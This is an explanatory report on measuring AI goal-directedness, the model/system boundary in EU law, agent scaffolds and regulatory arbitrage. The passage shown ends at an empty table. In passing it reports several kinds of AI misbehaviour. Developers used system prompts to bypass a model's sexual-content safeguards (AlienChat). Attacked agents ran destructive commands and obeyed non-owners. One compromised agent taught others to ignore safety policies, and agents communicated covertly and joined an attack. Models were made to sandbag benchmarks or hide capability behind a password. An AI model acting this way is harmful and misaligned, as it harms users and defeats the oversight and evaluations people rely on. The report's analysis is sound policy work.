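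MacDermott and colleagues measure one part of agency, goal-directedness, by asking how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice between n options:

goal-directedness = average of ln q − ln(1/n)

Here q is the probability that the best goal-based prediction gave to the action the system actually took. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based prediction also gives that move 80 per cent, so the mouse's score is:

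0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off would also score 0.69 per decision. The measure therefore reflects how strong the evidence of a goal is, regardless of how sophisticated the system is. MacDermott and colleagues confirmed this in a small grid world. Enlarging the target from one square to three lowered a perfect player's score from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

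A measurement of goal-directedness depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. An observer would have to choose something outside the model, such as whether a server stays secure, and could miss a goal that nobody thought to measure.

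Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise measures of this kind for confusing goal-directedness with ability. A system may miss its goal because it can't do better or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Their measure separates the two:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

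In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the measurements were imprecise. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to build an 18-centimetre tower but builds one of 17 centimetres, it gains 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures badly still scores 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its measuring skill allows.

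Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 for goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. All the models are now well behind the frontier, so the method is more useful than the scores. But the method estimates a model's abilities from how it does on parts of the task, which is a problem for regulation because a model that deliberately underperformed on those parts too could look fully goal-directed.

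A 2026 study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with attempts to read information about the goal from an agent's internal activity. The agent performed well when the researchers altered a task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An observer who saw only the unaltered tasks might have overestimated how firmly the agent pursued its goal.

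Other researchers use broader checklists. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, meaning that it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, meaning that it affects the world without a person in between
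- goal-directedness, meaning that it acts as if it had a measurable objective
- long-term planning, meaning that its decisions build on one another or look far ahead.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), the complexity of their goals, and generality. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system also refers to "varying levels of autonomy", but it requires so little autonomy that a payroll program meets the minimum.

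Such profiles describe a system more fully than a yes-or-no label does, but a law that applied only to agents would need cut-offs, and neither list provides them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which documents agentic systems, includes those that show a combination of Chan and colleagues' characteristics "to some significant degree", rather than adopting a single definition of an agent.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

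In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that these disagreements have a deeper cause. They start from a standard account with four conditions: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can check each condition only after making a choice that the system doesn't determine. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

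An observer deciding whether a thermostat is an agent has to choose whether to count the heater as part of it. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own test depends on this choice too. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, so the observer needs a principle for excluding trivial goals. A thermostat that turns on in the cold and off in the heat adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires changing the rule it follows.

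Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them. One option, based on Dennett's work, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal proof still has to be worked out.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion about goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Each answer can fit everything the mouse has done so far, but the answers predict different behaviour in a new maze. The paper also shows that goals become much harder to model when two mice compete, because each has to guess what the other is thinking.

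Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are weaker. In a maze without cheese, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse a score of 0 for pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that all behaviour is then equally goal-directed, because 0 is also the highest possible score. But the score measures evidence, and a mouse's behaviour in such a maze gives no evidence about whether it is pursuing cheese.

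Hubinger and colleagues' definition, written years earlier, suggests a reply to Abel and colleagues. Whether a program compares possible routes before choosing one doesn't depend on who is observing it. This reply works for the warehouse programs, because anyone can read their code. It works less well for a neural network, because researchers still have to decide which patterns of activity count as options and which count as an objective.

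A better reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still be useful. A car is motionless relative to its passengers, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. A law could similarly specify where an agent's boundary lies, which effects of its actions matter and which changes the agent must adapt to. Abel and colleagues show that someone has to make these choices, but not that all choices are equally good for a given purpose.

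### Capability or architecture?

Most of these tests are capability-based in the broad sense, because they depend on what a system does or would do. Even Everitt and colleagues' measure, which is meant to remove the effect of ability, depends on task results.

| Test | Type | Result for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device hypothesis | Capability-based | Borderline |
| Adapting to different effects | Capability-based for the finished system, partly architecture-based if its creation counts | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its designers |
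| Internal search | Architecture-based | Not an optimizer |
| Goal-directedness score | Capability-based | The highest possible score for each decision |
| Chan and colleagues' four characteristics | Mostly capability-based, though some of the wording refers to design and training | Direct and goal-directed, but doesn't plan |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions | Capability-based | Very simple goal, almost no generality |

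The internal search test differs from the law's architecture tests because it depends on what the finished system contains. A compute test, for example, depends on how much computation was used in training. A large training run can produce a system that does no search, and a programmer can write a search program by hand without any training.

### The four test cases

The rules engine is a device. Describing it as an agent that wants to pay people what the legislation requires would not make it easier to predict, because the observer would still need all the rules. It doesn't search, and if the effects of its payments changed, it would keep paying the same amounts until programmers rewrote it. It rates high on only one item on Chan and colleagues' list, directness of impact, and only if no official checks its decisions.

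The scorecard isn't an agent either. It only adds up points, but the process that produced it searched for the points that best fitted past loans, which makes that process an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The scorecard would pass Kenton and colleagues' test only in combination with that process, and the combined system's goal would be to predict accurately, not to refuse or grant loans.

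The tests can give different results for the hiring pipeline. It resembles AlphaGo's network in that "it wants to put the most suitable candidates first" is a much shorter description than a list of the model's parameters, so the behavioural test would probably classify it as an agent. For the causal test, researchers could change the fixed code so that it invited the lowest-ranked candidates. If nobody told the model about the change, it would keep ranking as before and fail. If its instructions described the change, it might reverse the ranking and pass. The pipeline directly affects applicants, but it does little long-term planning.

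The small-model agent has the best claim to be an agent. It chooses its own steps, acts through its tools without a person in between, and can try a different tool when one stops working. So it does well on Chan and colleagues' list, and it passes the causal test for any change it can notice during a task. It is less clear whether it is an optimizer. The small model may have copied the results of its teacher's planning without learning to plan, much as the lookup table copies the search program. But even if the model itself doesn't search, the system as a whole does if the code around the model makes it propose several plans and keep the best one.

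## Scaffolds, tools and pipelines: where the system begins and ends

The small-model agent may search through possible plans even if the model inside it does not, so the agent may count as an optimizer even if the model does not. A similar problem arises in law. The EU AI Act gives some duties to providers of general-purpose AI models and others to providers and deployers of AI systems. If it is unclear where the model ends, companies can disagree about which of them has to test a product, and courts may struggle to decide who is to blame when the product does harm.

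### How "model" came to mean two things

To look for an agreed boundary, Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also went through more than 80 laws, standards and policy documents by hand. The two searches produced 83 definitions of an AI system but only 43 of an AI model, with some counted twice.

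Most of the official definitions derive from Russell and Norvig's textbook and a 2019 OECD report that adapted it. The standards body ISO, the US agency NIST and the EU all drew on the OECD's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The academic search covered only papers in English and may have missed other traditions.

The textbook used "model" to mean a program's picture of the world. A household robot, for example, might use a model to predict that food in a closed fridge is spoiling, while another part of its software decides what to do about it. The OECD's 2019 report kept this meaning. But this meaning does not suit a language model, which writes the answer or chooses the action itself. By 2024 the OECD was also using "model" for anything that turns inputs into outputs, including the part of a program that picks its actions. Sun and colleagues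 found five senses of the word in a single OECD document.

The OECD's 2019 account of a system was also unclear about whether people can be part of one. It said that a system consists of sensors, a logic that turns what they detect into outputs, and actuators that act on those outputs. On a strict reading, the scorecard is not a system because it has no actuator. But the OECD's diagram allows the actuator to be human, which would make the loan officer part of the system.

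### Sorting the parts

Sun and colleagues draw a simpler boundary. Only the trained parameters and their architecture belong to the model, while the interface, any other components and the configuration that connects them belong to the system. These working definitions are for neural networks, so they do not settle what to call the parts of the rules engine, which has no trained parameters.

| Part | What it does | Where it belongs |
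|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model turns inputs into outputs | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Adds a small set of trained numbers to a model whose own numbers stay fixed | Model |
| System prompt | Gives the model the developer's standing instructions | System |
| Temperature setting | Controls how much chance affects the choice of each token | System |
| Retrieval database | Supplies documents that the software adds to the prompt | System, if the developer built it in |
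| Hand-written filter | Blocks inputs or outputs that match fixed rules | System |
| Trained filter | Blocks text that it has learned to recognise as harmful | Depends on the case |
| User's question | Starts the work | Neither, because it is an input |
| An agent's tools | Search the web, run code or send messages | Open question |

An adapter is part of the model because it does nothing on its own. For the same reason, Sun and colleagues treat a mixture-of-experts model as one model rather than several. A trained filter is harder to classify, but since it has its own parameters and can work without the language model, it is most consistent to treat it as a second model within the same system.

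This boundary is easy to apply because an inspector only has to check whether a part contains trained parameters. But it depends on how someone made the part rather than what it does. A developer who wants a chatbot to flirt could train an adapter on flirtatious conversations or write a paragraph of instructions. The adapter changes the model and the instructions change only the system, though users might not notice any difference.

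Companies also use "model" and "system" inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called the equivalent documents "system cards" since GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product. Sun and colleagues argue that a company that sells a model together with filters is still a model provider, whatever it calls the package.

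Where the system's boundary is drawn can also affect whether a remedy addresses the original complaint. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. OpenAI got the service restored by giving users more information and more control over their data. It did not say publicly whether it had removed any personal data from the model.

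In the United States, a settlement with the facial recognition company Clearview AI limited who could use its database of faces but let it keep selling the algorithm that matches them. European regulators objected to the whole process, starting with the collection of the photos. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law explain most of this contrast, but the American settlement was possible only because the database and the algorithm could be separated.

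### The AlienChat case

A criminal case in Shanghai raised the question of whether a chatbot's words come from the model or from the app around it. The case concerned AlienChat, a companion app whose users chatted with AI characters. Its developers connected it to a foreign company's language model and wrote system prompts that bypassed the model's restrictions on sexual content.

According to 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a newspaper report on the case, the app had more than 116,000 registered users, and about 24,000 of them paid a total of 3.63 million yuan. Investigators examined 12,495 chats from a random sample of 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29 per cent, as obscene. All but nine of the sampled users had at least one such chat.

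The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual text was a property of the language model, and that their app only gave people access to it. The trial court looked at what the defendants had added, especially the prompts. In September 2025 it convicted two people of producing obscene materials for profit. One was sentenced to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Sun and colleagues' definitions lead to the same result, because the defendants had changed the system's behaviour without changing the model.

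The authorities disagreed about whether the defendants had produced the material or only disseminated it. According to 刘 (2026), *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, the police detained one defendant for production, prosecutors prosecuted the case as dissemination, and the court convicted him of production. The dispute is partly about the system's boundary. If the text came from the model, the app only passed it on, but if the prompts shaped the text, the people who wrote them helped to make it. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" but left the sentences unchanged.

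A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, heard a case about a similar app that also generated images, reported in 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the developers had built, and that the developers had real control over the output.

Control is a better basis for blame than the boundary between model and system. If the AlienChat developers had removed the restrictions with an adapter instead of a prompt, the fault would lie in the model under Sun and colleagues' definitions, and the foreign company that trained it might seem to be to blame. Under a test of control, the app's developers would still be to blame. But both Chinese cases involved people who deliberately broke a model's safeguards, so they are a poor guide to cases where an ordinary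 prompt causes harm by accident.

### What official bodies call an agent

Agents make the boundary harder to draw because much of what they do happens outside the model. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, there is broad agreement that an agent must process input from its environment and take actions that may affect it. A thermostat does both, so meeting this condition is not enough to make something an agent. The Commission does not treat agents as a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

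*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower description of an agent, which would exclude a thermostat. Under this description, an agent breaks a goal into steps, uses outside tools, carries out steps without asking for approval each time, changes things in the world, and adjusts its plans based on the results. The EU's data protection supervisor also emphasises the pursuit of goals with limited human involvement.

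Other bodies are still working on their terms. In February 2026 the OECD compared common descriptions of agentic AI with its own definition of an AI system and proposed sorting agents by features such as autonomy and adaptiveness. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards the same month. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that ISO was amending its terminology standard, and they expected the new version to cover agents. So far, official bodies have mostly treated agents as one kind of AI system, but they differ over which features distinguish them.

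Anthropic drew a more practical distinction in a 2024 guide for software developers. In a workflow, code written in advance determines when the software calls the model and what happens next, whereas in an agent the model decides which steps to take and which tools to use. By this test the hiring pipeline is a workflow, because the same code runs after every ranking, and the small-model system is an agent. The distinction is useful to testers, who can list every path through a workflow but not every path an agent might take. It would be a bad way to limit a law's scope, because a workflow that rejects thousands of job applicants can do more harm than an agent that books restaurants.

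### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold can make a model far more capable without changing it. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is:

0.9^10 = 35 per cent

Now suppose the scaffold checks each step and gives the model one more try if it failed. If the checks catch every mistake, the chance of getting a step right rises to 1 − 0.1^2, or 99 per cent, and the chance of completing the task becomes:

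0.99^10 = 90 per cent

Real checks miss some mistakes, and a model that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the actual gain is usually smaller. But scaffolds also let models do things that better answers alone would not achieve. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University tested GPT-4 Turbo on about 2,300 real software problems. It solved 1.3 per cent of them when it received some relevant files and had to answer at once. With SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it search, edit and run code, it solved 12.5 per cent. Current models score much higher, but the model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the surrounding software.

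Tools also create new ways to do damage. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which researchers attacked working agents that had e-mail, persistent memory and command-line access. The agents carried out destructive commands and obeyed people who were not their owners. A model that only returned text could have written those commands but not run them.

The surrounding software can also make a model safer. An agent that summarises someone's e-mails needs permission to read them but not to send or delete any. A developer could write "do not delete e-mails" in the system prompt, but the model might ignore this, particularly if a malicious message told it to. Nannini and colleagues recommend not giving the agent a delete function. Testing the model alone would not cover this safeguard.

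Adding tools takes no training compute, so it can never bring a company over the one-third threshold for becoming a model provider, however much more capable the system becomes. Sun and colleagues doubt that compute is the right measure even for changes to the model itself, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. Under their own boundary, the scaffold is part of the system rather than the model, so a company that adds tools by building a scaffold still has not modified the model.

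### What EU law covers and what it leaves out

The builder of a scaffold can still have duties as the provider of an AI system. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of the AI Act's definition, and that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates both the model and the system. The model company is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider is responsible for the system. The agent's provider is entitled to technical documentation from the model company and should take the model's known limitations into account.

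Most of a provider's duties then depend on what its agent does. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine groups, including customer service, recruitment and coding, and list the laws likely to apply to each. Most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. But an agent that screens CVs is high-risk under the AI Act, while the provider of one that summarises meetings has only transparency duties. The researchers therefore advise providers to start by listing everything an agent can do, the data it uses and the people it affects.

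Nannini and colleagues also identify several gaps, one of which concerns people who never chose to use the agent. Someone who talks to a chatbot must be told that it is an AI system, but an agent may also e-mail strangers or change another person's account. They think the duty to inform extends to these people, and that an agent's provider may find it hard even to identify them all.

EU law leaves a larger gap for agents that are not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues think the EU's general product safety law probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover such software, but it is meant to protect products against attack, not people from what a product does in normal use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law requires the provider of such an agent to show beforehand that the agent will not harm people.

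The small-model agent falls into this gap. The model's provider probably has to document the model but does not have to assess it for dangerous capabilities. If the agent has no high-risk use, the agent's provider has to avoid banned practices and tell people they are dealing with AI. Nobody has to find out whether the model and tools together can break into a company's servers.

The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers designating the model as posing systemic risk. Providers of models that already have this status must also consider how people might use them in agents. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Both measures place the duty on the company that trained the model, which may know nothing about a particular scaffold, especially if anyone can download the model.

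### Who provides the hiring pipeline

In the hiring pipeline, ordinary code turns each CV into text and adds instructions about the job before the language model ranks the candidates. More code then acts on the ranking. The company that developed the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Who provides the high-risk system depends on who assembled the other parts and where the system ends.

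Suppose a software vendor (the provider) sells the first half, up to the ranking, to an employer (the deployer) as a recruitment tool. The vendor's instructions require a recruiter to review each ranking, and the vendor has assessed the tool on that basis. The employer then writes 20 lines of code that reject everyone ranked below tenth.

If the system ends with the ranking, the employer has misused it but not changed it. The employer is still a deployer, and has broken its duty to follow the instructions. If the system also includes the 20 lines, the employer has changed it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties to assess and document it. Removing the human review probably qualifies, because the vendor did not plan for that change and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk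 systems.

The wider boundary makes more sense here because the whole pipeline affects the rejected applicants, and only the employer knows that nobody reads the rankings. With a narrow boundary, the vendor's assessment would be correct but would describe a form of the product that no longer exists.

The table shows how the roles change with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Provider of the high-risk system | Deployer |
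|---|---|---|
| Vendor sells a ranking tool, and recruiters review the rankings as instructed | Vendor | Employer |
| Vendor sells a tool that also sends the rejections | Vendor | Employer |
| Employer adds automatic rejections that the vendor ruled out | Probably the employer | Employer |
| Employer sells the vendor's tool to other firms under its own name | Employer | The other firms |
| Employer writes all the code around a model that it rents | Employer | Employer |
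| Employer uses an office agent for hiring, although the agent's provider has consistently excluded this | Employer | Employer |

An employer that rents a model and writes a few pages of code may not realize it has a provider's duties. It may also lack the information to carry them out, since it cannot examine the model's training data. The Act partly deals with this by requiring suppliers to help providers of high-risk systems.

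Data protection law allocates responsibility differently. Nannini and colleagues describe guidance on agents that Spain's data protection authority published in February 2026. Under this guidance, an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose is responsible for the agent's use of personal data, however autonomously the agent works. The employer is therefore responsible for the applicants' data even when the vendor is the provider under the AI Act.

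### When a changed system becomes a new one

A provider's assessment covers the system as it was when it was assessed, but software changes constantly. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the AI Act has a test for whether a high-risk system remains the same after a change, but none for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same system.

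A change is a substantial modification if it happens after the system is on the market or in use, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A recital adds that the modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

The same change can therefore produce a new system in one company but not in another. Suppose two vendors replace the language model in their ranking tools with a newer one. The first planned for this in its assessment and specified tests that any replacement had to pass. The second did not, and its new model treats some applicants less fairly than the old one did. The second vendor probably has a new system, while the first may not. This approach favors vendors that plan carefully, but Ferrario doubts that anyone can foresee every change,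 especially in systems built on generative AI.

Agents can also change without anyone updating them. Nannini and colleagues think an agent remains the same system when it chooses from a documented set of tools, looks up documents or learns from earlier messages in a conversation, as long as its provider tested for this. If it keeps adjusting its parameters after release in ways the provider did not assess, it may become a new system.

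The hardest case is gradual drift, in which an agent accumulates memory over months or discovers new ways of combining its tools, so there may be no single moment when the system changed. Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping dated records of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, and regularly comparing its behaviour with the original tests.

They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced "cannot currently" go on the EU market. That was too strong even in April, because the relevant duties had not started to apply, and the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Whether a changed system is still the same system will matter as soon as the duties apply, because systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

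Ferrario offers a more general test, adapted from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same as long as three things do: its function, the standards it is supposed to meet (such as accuracy and fairness), and how well it meets them overall. He applies this test to an imaginary hospital system that prioritises emergency patients. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Its accuracy remains stable, but many doctors believe it is now substantially different, and some no longer trust it. By Ferrario's test, it has probably become a different system, because the new rules changed the standards it has to meet.

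Ferrario would group overall performance into a few broad levels, such as high, medium and low, so that not every small dip in accuracy creates a new system. This makes the test practical but gives a lot of power to whoever designs the overall score. Suppose a provider averages accuracy and fairness, each out of 100. If accuracy rises from 80 to 90 and fairness falls from 90 to 80, the average stays at 85 and the system counts as the same, although it now treats some people worse. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify their weightings, which would let an inspector object but would not determine which weighting is right.

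Different problems arise because there is no test for whether two systems that exist at the same time are the same system. If a vendor sells one ranking tool under three names and a regulator finds that one of them discriminates, it is unclear whether the finding applies to the other two. Ferrario also imagines an authority buying face recognition for two airports. Both products use the same models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs much more. The authority considers them the same system, but the vendor does not.

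EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but the AI Act has no such rule for hiring tools or other high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product. Ferrario would compare the two systems' function, standards and current performance. This works well for the airports, where speed matters only if it is one of the agreed standards, but less well for identical copies of a ranking tool at two employers. If one copy performs worse because its applicants have more varied careers, the copies could count as different systems under this test, even though a regulator most needs to compare them in such a case.

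### One system or many

Some products contain several agents, for example one that plans the work and others that search, write and check. Sun and colleagues allow one AI system to be part of another, so both the individual agents and the group can count as systems. If one company designed the agents as a group, it makes sense to assess them together, as the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems propose for designs that split a task among several components.

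Testing the agents separately would miss risks that arise when they interact. Nannini and colleagues describe attacks in which each agent's contribution looks harmless, and a case in which one compromised agent taught others to ignore safety policies. They also criticise ISO's impact assessment standard for not explaining how to include people affected only by an agent to which another agent delegated some of the work.

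Deciding what counts as the system is harder when nobody designed the group of agents. An applicant's agent might negotiate an interview with an employer's agent even though their providers have never dealt with each other. Sun and colleagues define a system to include the configuration that connects its parts. These agents share no configuration, so under that definition they are separate systems, and neither provider is clearly responsible for what happens between them.

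Agents can also make connections that their developer did not intend. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and joined an attack on another company the month before. If a definition includes only the connections a developer planned, agents that communicate in unplanned ways count as separate systems even while they work together. A definition based on how the agents actually interact would cover them as a group, but an inspector could apply it only after someone had noticed the communication.

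## Regulatory arbitrage: which definitions can be escaped, and at what price

Once lawmakers define an AI system, companies can redesign their products to fall outside the definition. The redesign is regulatory arbitrage if the product's effects stay much the same. For example, a lender engages in arbitrage if it escapes a rule on biased scoring by describing its software differently while keeping the bias, but not if it escapes the rule by removing the bias, since that is what lawmakers wanted.

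### When escape pays

A company gains from arbitrage if:

cost of the change + value of lost performance + expected penalty < cost of complying

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The public loses if this condition holds and the redesigned product is as risky as the old one.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. These are upper estimates from before the high-risk duties applied, so the typical cost may be much lower. The paper compares them with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, but the Act reserves fines of that size for banned practices. The fine for breaking the high-risk duties is up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue.

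Suppose complying would cost €400,000, a redesign would cost €50,000 without affecting performance, and the fine would be €15 million. If the chance of a fine is 2 per cent, the redesign costs €350,000 including the expected penalty, which is less than complying. If the chance is 3 per cent, it costs €500,000, which is more. Real fines are usually well below the maximum, so the chance of a fine would normally have to be higher than this to deter anyone.

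Unclear definitions encourage arbitrage because a company with a plausible reading of the law may well win its case. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort companies' possible strategies by how much of the AI Act each would avoid. A company can try to place its product outside the Act's scope, fit it into an exemption, or accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties.

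They give a precedent from another field for each. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead, producing crops with similar qualities that fell outside the rules. Breeders had used radiation for decades, but the law gave them a reason to prefer it. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, which faced less demanding environmental rules than a passenger car.

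The rule on crops is the closest parallel to an architecture-based definition of AI, because it depended on the technique, and producers could change the technique while selling much the same product.

A company could also try to escape the AI Act by moving the AI abroad. The Act applies to foreign providers if people use the system's output in the EU. A company might therefore send the output to an employee outside the EU, who makes a decision that affects someone inside it, and argue that only the decision crossed the border. One of the Act's recitals extends the rules to output "intended to be used in the Union" to prevent circumvention, but the company could still dispute whether the employee's decision counts as the system's output.

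An American case suggests that judges may not exempt a company from a law just because its servers are elsewhere. Google argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photos and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

The Act exempts systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. This exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could label its work as research while expecting to use some of the data or models in its products. The Act also has exemptions for open-source software, and Yew and colleagues worry that a company could claim one while withholding the documentation, or release a model that costs so much to run that hardly anyone else can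 use it. The open-source exemptions are of little use for avoiding regulation of the products that worry regulators most, because they don't cover high-risk systems, and models with systemic risk lose most of the benefit.

### Adding a human reviewer

Putting a person between the software and the decision is often the cheapest change. Yew and colleagues suggest that a provider could then argue that its product is not an AI system because it only gives advice and has no real autonomy. The argument is weak because the Act counts recommendations as outputs and requires very little autonomy.

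A human reviewer is more useful for escaping a function test that depends on how much the software contributes to a decision. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year, and a recruiter who costs €30 an hour takes one minute to approve the software's verdict on each. The reviews would cost €5,000 a year. People tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI, so the recruiter would probably miss most of the software's mistakes.

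California's privacy regulations make this escape more expensive, because simply approving the output does not count as human involvement. If a review thorough enough to count takes ten minutes per application, the reviews cost €50,000. The stricter rule also makes the escape less harmful, because a recruiter who reads the applications may correct some of the mistakes.

### Wrapping AI in ordinary software

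A company can also surround AI with ordinary code and present the product as traditional software, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing". In one design, AI processes the inputs before fixed rules produce the result. This design should not escape the AI Act, which excludes only systems whose rules are defined "solely" by people.

In another design, AI generates data in advance and an ordinary program uses it. A developer might have a language model read 50,000 old CVs and produce a list of 400 keywords with points for each. Staff approve the list, and a short program adds up each applicant's points. The Commission applies the word "infers" to the building stage, so this program is arguably an AI system. But an inspector would find only a list that a person could have written, and the company might claim that a person wrote it. As with the two scorecards, only the development records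 would show whether that was true.

This escape hurts performance more on some tasks than on others. The manual scorecard ranked borrowers almost as well as the one that algorithms helped to build, so a lender would lose little by switching. A keyword list would do much worse than a language model at reading CVs, because it would miss applicants who described the right experience in other words. No list of hand-written rules could replace the model in the small-model agent.

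### Choosing the most convenient purpose

Yew and colleagues describe a company that sells a product to schools but presents it as a general-purpose model, with education as one of many uses. The AI Act lists several educational uses as high-risk, but it places fewer duties on providers of general-purpose models, even models that pose systemic risk. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would block much of this, because a provider that advertises a system for almost any use would have to exclude the high-risk uses consistently.

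A provider may avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk obligations by defining its product's purpose too narrowly. It could exclude hiring and education in all its documents while expecting some customers to use the product for those purposes anyway. Under Article 25, a customer that does so becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it probably knows far less than the original provider about how the product works. Microsoft benefited from a similar division of roles under the GDPR when it argued that a school, as the "controller" of students' data, had to answer the students' questions about that data.

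Customers can also try to avoid a provider's duties by adapting a high-risk system with written instructions instead of further training. They can then argue that they have not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

### What companies have actually done

Most of these moves are still hypothetical. Yew and colleagues say there is little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act in these ways. They included moves that would comply with the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and save money, so a company would have a motive to use them, but this isn't evidence that any company has. Companies have also had little need to escape the high-risk duties, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

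The documented cases of arbitrage are less direct. Many employers have published no audit under New York City's Local Law 144, but nobody can tell how many arranged their hiring to stay outside it. Workday, which sells recruitment software, has openly lobbied for a narrower definition, proposing that laws cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. That definition would make arbitrage unnecessary.

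DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that this figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had learned. The example shows how narrow accounting can make a capable model look cheap. No legal duty depended on the figure, so this is not evidence that DeepSeek was avoiding a law.

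The best-known precedent for cheating on capability tests is Volkswagen, whose cars reduced their emissions when they detected an official test. Researchers have since prompted GPT-4 and Claude to do badly on chosen benchmarks, and have trained other models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. An equivalent trick is therefore possible with language models, but Yew and colleagues present no evidence that a company has used it on a regulator.

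### What escape costs under each test

| Test | What the company has to change | Cost in performance | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
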